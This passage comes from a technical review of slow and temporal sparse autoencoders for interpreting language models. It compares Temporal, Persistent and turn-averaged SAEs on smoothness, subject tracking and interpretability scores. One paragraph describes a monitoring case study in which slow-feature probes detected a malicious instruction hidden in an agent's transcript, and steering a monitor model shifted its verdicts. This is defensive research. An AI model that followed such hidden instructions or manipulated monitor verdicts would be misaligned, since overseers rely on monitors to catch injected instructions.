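| New part | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Three standard SAEs | 0.35 to 0.37 | 0.54 |

The scores support the conclusion that standard SAEs resemble the fast half more than the slow half, but not Lubana and colleagues' stronger conclusion that they resemble only the fast half. The predictable part's high score for resembling the slow half is not very surprising, because a simple moving average of the hidden states should also resemble it.

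The same caution applies to the test on event boundaries. GPT-5 wrote 50 stories with clearly separated events, and the researchers compared how similar the codes were for pairs of tokens from the same event and from different events. In the predictable part, tokens from the same event had much more similar codes. In the new part and in standard SAEs, similarity was low for both kinds of pairs. But tokens from the same event are also closer together in the text, and moving averages taken a few tokens apart share most of their input, so they would look alike even in a text without events. A better control would compare pairs of tokens at equal distances, some with a boundary between them and some without.

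A different experiment is harder to explain by averaging. The researchers turned a random walk on a small graph into text by giving each node an ordinary word, such as "apple". With enough of this text as context, the language model's predictions followed the graph. Only the predictable part of the code clearly showed the graph's layout. When the researchers replaced this part at the last token with another node's, the model's predictions shifted to that node's neighbours for 4 of the 9 nodes. None of the other codes allowed such edits. The predictable part therefore contains information that the model uses, at least in this artificial task.

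It is less clear whether people can interpret the predictable part feature by feature. Lubana and colleagues applied the usual procedure for describing features only to the new part, where they found features for optimism, manipulation, universities and slang. The predictable part isn't sparse. When Luo and colleagues trained the method themselves, the full code had about 2,700 active entries per token on Pythia-160M and 3,700 on Gemma-2-2B, compared with about 20 in a standard SAE. Listing thousands of features at every token isn't useful, but people can interpret the predictable part through maps showing which tokens have similar codes in it.

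The predictable part's contribution also depends on the measure. It accounts for most of the reconstruction's length, but alone it explains only 11% to 17% of the variance, while the new part alone explains 64% to 66%. Variance excludes a signal's average, so much of the predictable part may be a component that all texts share.

### Persistent SAEs: a memory for each feature

Persistent SAEs, whose learned carry-over rates indicated how long features last, don't reserve a group of features for slow signals. The encoder computes a sparse activation a(t) for each feature as usual, but the decoder reads a state h(t) that also contains earlier activations:

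h(t) = λh(t−1) + (1 − λ)a(t)

Suppose a feature in a Persistent SAE has λ = 0.9 and is active once, with strength 10. Its state rises from 0 to 1, then falls to 0.9, 0.81 and so on. This fading average is part of the SAE's output, whereas Földiák's trace rule used a similar average during learning.

The loss does not reward slowness. A feature learns a long memory only if remembering helps to reconstruct later hidden states, so the timescales reflect the language model. When Luo and colleagues initialized λ in five different ways on Pythia-160M, the median stayed stable, ending between 0.134 and 0.142 each time. When all features had to share a single λ, it settled near 0.04, so only a minority of features benefit from a long memory.

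By contrast, the smoothness of the slow states is largely built in, because the formula multiplies every new activation by 1 − λ. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this and measured the smoothness of both the states and the activations feeding them, for the slowest 1% of features. On Gemma, the states scored 0.03 (lower is smoother), but the activations scored 0.26, which is rougher than the 0.14 for a standard SAE's features. The slow features switch on and off, and the average fills the gaps.

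#### Slow features score lower

Luo and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to score how well short descriptions predict a feature's activity. In this table, "slow" means the 1% of Persistent SAE features with the largest λ, and "fast" means the 50% with the smallest.

| Features | Smoothness, Pythia | Smoothness, Gemma | Automated interpretability, Pythia | Automated interpretability, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
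| BatchTopK, all | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Matryoshka, all | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Temporal SAE, high-level | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Temporal SAE, low-level | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Persistent SAE, slow | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Persistent SAE, fast | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In Persistent SAEs, the slow features are clearly harder to describe than the fast ones. However, the scores cover only the activations at single tokens, not the states. The two are nearly the same for fast features, but for slow features the unscored state is the part that changes slowly.

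The table also shows conflicting results for Temporal SAEs. Luo and colleagues' smoothness figures for the two groups of features match those of Bhalla and colleagues exactly on Gemma, but the order is reversed on Pythia. There, Bhalla and colleagues found the high-level features smoother (0.09 against 0.17), while Luo and colleagues found them rougher (0.18 against 0.11). Both used the same layer, measure and sparsity budget. Luo and colleagues gave the two reconstruction terms weights of 0.2 and 0.8, whereas the published formula adds them equally. But they also used those weights on Gemma, where the results agree, so the weights alone can't explain the reversal.

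They also compared the high-level and low-level groups on the persistence measure R, which tracks how long the hidden state keeps pointing in a feature's direction after the feature has been active, and found no clear separation. In Persistent SAEs, by contrast, features with a larger λ consistently had a larger R. A contrastive loss on neighbouring tokens may therefore make features change slowly from one token to the next without selecting those that last for hundreds of tokens.

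#### Following the subject

Luo and colleagues joined segments of MMLU questions from different subjects and trained linear probes to classify each token by its current subject. The probes used either a small share of the features or all of them. The scores below are for Gemma-2-2B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The middle rows are a control in which they averaged the activations of an already trained BatchTopK SAE over time.

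| Representation | Order in which features are added | Score with 1% of features | Score with all features | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Random | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| BatchTopK, averaged with λ = 0.9 | Random | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| BatchTopK, averaged with a learned λ for each feature | Slowest first | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Persistent SAE | Random | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
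| Persistent SAE | Slowest first | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.73 |

The slowest 1% of Persistent SAE features contain nearly all the subject information that the probe can get from the whole dictionary. Selecting these features required no subject labels, and selecting features with labels did only slightly better. This is good evidence that learned slowness can identify the features that carry subject information.

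Still, simple averaging gave the highest score in the table, 0.91, for an ordinary SAE with λ = 0.9 when the probe could use every feature, though its reconstruction was poor. Someone who wants to follow a text's subject with a probe could just average an ordinary SAE's features. The Persistent SAE has the advantage of gathering the information in a few features while still reconstructing the hidden states well.

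Averaging also accounts for much of how well the Persistent SAE separates subjects. Luo and colleagues compared its slow features at pairs of tokens in one text made of four subjects. The average similarity between states was 0.57 higher within a subject than across subjects, but the difference was only 0.03 for the activations that feed those states. On the same text, the difference was 0.14 for the Temporal SAE's high-level features, which are not averaged in this way.

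The subject doesn't seem to belong to single features either, and Luo and colleagues conclude that information about it is spread over groups of features. For each feature, they found the eight others most often active near it. These partners tended to share a topic, such as sport or family. For up to 256 tokens, the partners were more active when a new document continued the previous subject than when the subject changed. This difference was larger for the partners than for the feature itself.

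In a monitoring case study, a probe using slow features could detect a malicious instruction hidden in an AI agent's transcript hundreds of tokens after the instruction appeared. Steering a monitoring model with slow features also changed its verdict more than steering with other features did.

### Averaging a whole reply

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, remove variation within a reply altogether. They average the hidden states over one turn of a conversation and train an ordinary SAE on the result:

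x̄ = (1/T) Σₜ x(t)

loss = ‖x̄ − dec(enc(x̄))‖²

Here T is the number of tokens in the turn, and enc and dec are the encoder and decoder. They used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a dictionary of 32,768 features and a budget of 128 per turn. Each feature has a single value for the whole turn, so it is perfectly slow by definition. Der and colleagues call the average a low-pass filter, which SFA forbids.

They average over the turn because, in their experience, features for concepts often fire at scattered positions in a text instead of on neighbouring tokens. This agrees with the rough activations of Luo and colleagues' slow features. A loss that compares neighbouring tokens could miss a feature that fires this way, but an average includes its activity wherever it occurs in the turn.

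One example from Der and colleagues, picked by hand to illustrate the contrast, is the incorrect reply "The highest number below 100 that does not contain the digit 9 is 95" (the answer is 88). The turn-averaged SAE had an active feature for incorrect answers to puzzles about excluded digits. The strongest features of a standard SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, and none of them indicated an error.

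For a systematic comparison, they asked a Claude model to summarise each of 2,000 replies under 24 headings, such as topic, tone and certainty. In a test of "coverage", a judge saw a reply's summary and two lists of feature descriptions, and had to choose the list that described the reply more fully. In a test of "discrimination", the judge saw one list and had to pick the matching reply out of ten.

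| Feature list | Coverage: comparisons won | Discrimination: correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 87.9% | 73.9% |
| Standard, ranked by strongest activation | 67.0% | 95.0% |
| Standard, ranked by summed activation | 60.2% | 87.0% |
| Nested, ranked by summed activation | 31.5% | 70.6% |
| Nested, ranked by strongest activation | 3.4% | 57.3% |

The "nested" SAE processes single tokens, but half of its features must also reconstruct the turn's average. In principle this is a compromise, because it keeps detail about tokens, but it did worse than the turn-averaged SAE on both tests.

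The two tests reward different things. A rare word is often the quickest way to recognise a reply, but averaging removes most traces of rare words. A list of the tone, format and general subject describes a reply more fully, but also fits many other replies.

The coverage result depends heavily on which model is the judge and how it is prompted. In a check on the judging method, turn-averaged features won 83.1% of comparisons with one Claude model as judge. The figure fell to 49.1%, about chance, when the researchers supplied the beginning of the judge's answer, a common way to keep answers in a fixed format. With a smaller Claude model as judge, the same change raised the figure from 62.7% to 82.7%. A measure based on the similarity of text embeddings, which needs no judge, also ranked turn-averaged features first, but the margin was small. They scored 0.663, compared with 0.647 for the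 standard SAE with summed activations.

The method of describing features may also have favoured the turn-averaged ones. Claude read whole turns to describe a turn-averaged feature, but read text with the strongly activating tokens marked to describe a standard feature. Descriptions based on whole turns naturally sound more like summaries of a reply.

Researchers often explain a reply by drawing a graph of which features influenced which others. The clearest benefit of turn-averaged features is that they make this graph smaller. For a conversation of 10 turns and 250 tokens, a graph over four layers has about 5,000 possible nodes with turn-averaged features and 128,000 with standard ones. Der and colleagues tested such graphs by changing a feature throughout a turn and measuring the effect on another feature. The predicted and actual effects agreed fairly well for all three kinds of SAE,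 but least well for the turn-averaged one.

Later designs target lengths between one token and a whole turn. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) proposes SAEs that work on chunks of text. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) applies the idea to medical records and represents each concept as a bell-shaped "island" in time. As in Persistent SAEs, the designer chooses the shape in time, and the SAE learns each concept's duration from the data.

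### Why the readability scores disagree

Slow features do well on tests of following a subject or describing a whole reply. On tests of predicting a feature's activity from its description, they do no better or worse than ordinary features. This difference in results is partly due to how the prediction test works.

The test favours features that respond to a fixed string, because a reader can tell from a description exactly where they will be active. Among Luo and colleagues' examples, features for the phrase "U.S. Pat. No." and for a database command that creates a table both scored 1.00. A dictionary of only string detectors could score almost perfectly while revealing very little about how the model represents a text's meaning.

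The imaginary feature that is active at a random fifth of the tokens in football reports would do badly on this test. A person given the description "football" could pick out the right reports every time, but not the right tokens within them. Luo and colleagues found that their slower features are active unusually often at punctuation and conjunctions, while faster ones are active more often at nouns. A person could not tell from a description such as "football" that the feature will be active at a comma.

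Slow features may therefore be more readable than their scores suggest. Researchers could test this by giving a judge one feature's description and asking which whole passages activate that feature most. Der and colleagues' matching test is similar, but it uses 128 descriptions at once, so it can't show whether any one of them is accurate.

High scores also need a baseline. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, treats recovering true features, interpreting them and using them as separate problems. It cites a paper whose title states its finding, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. If features from a network with random weights can get similar scores, a score of 0.8 or 0.9 is weak evidence of what a trained model has learned. Training a Persistent SAE on a random transformer would be a useful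 check for slow features too, because it could show how much of their slowness and readability comes from the text and the averaging alone.
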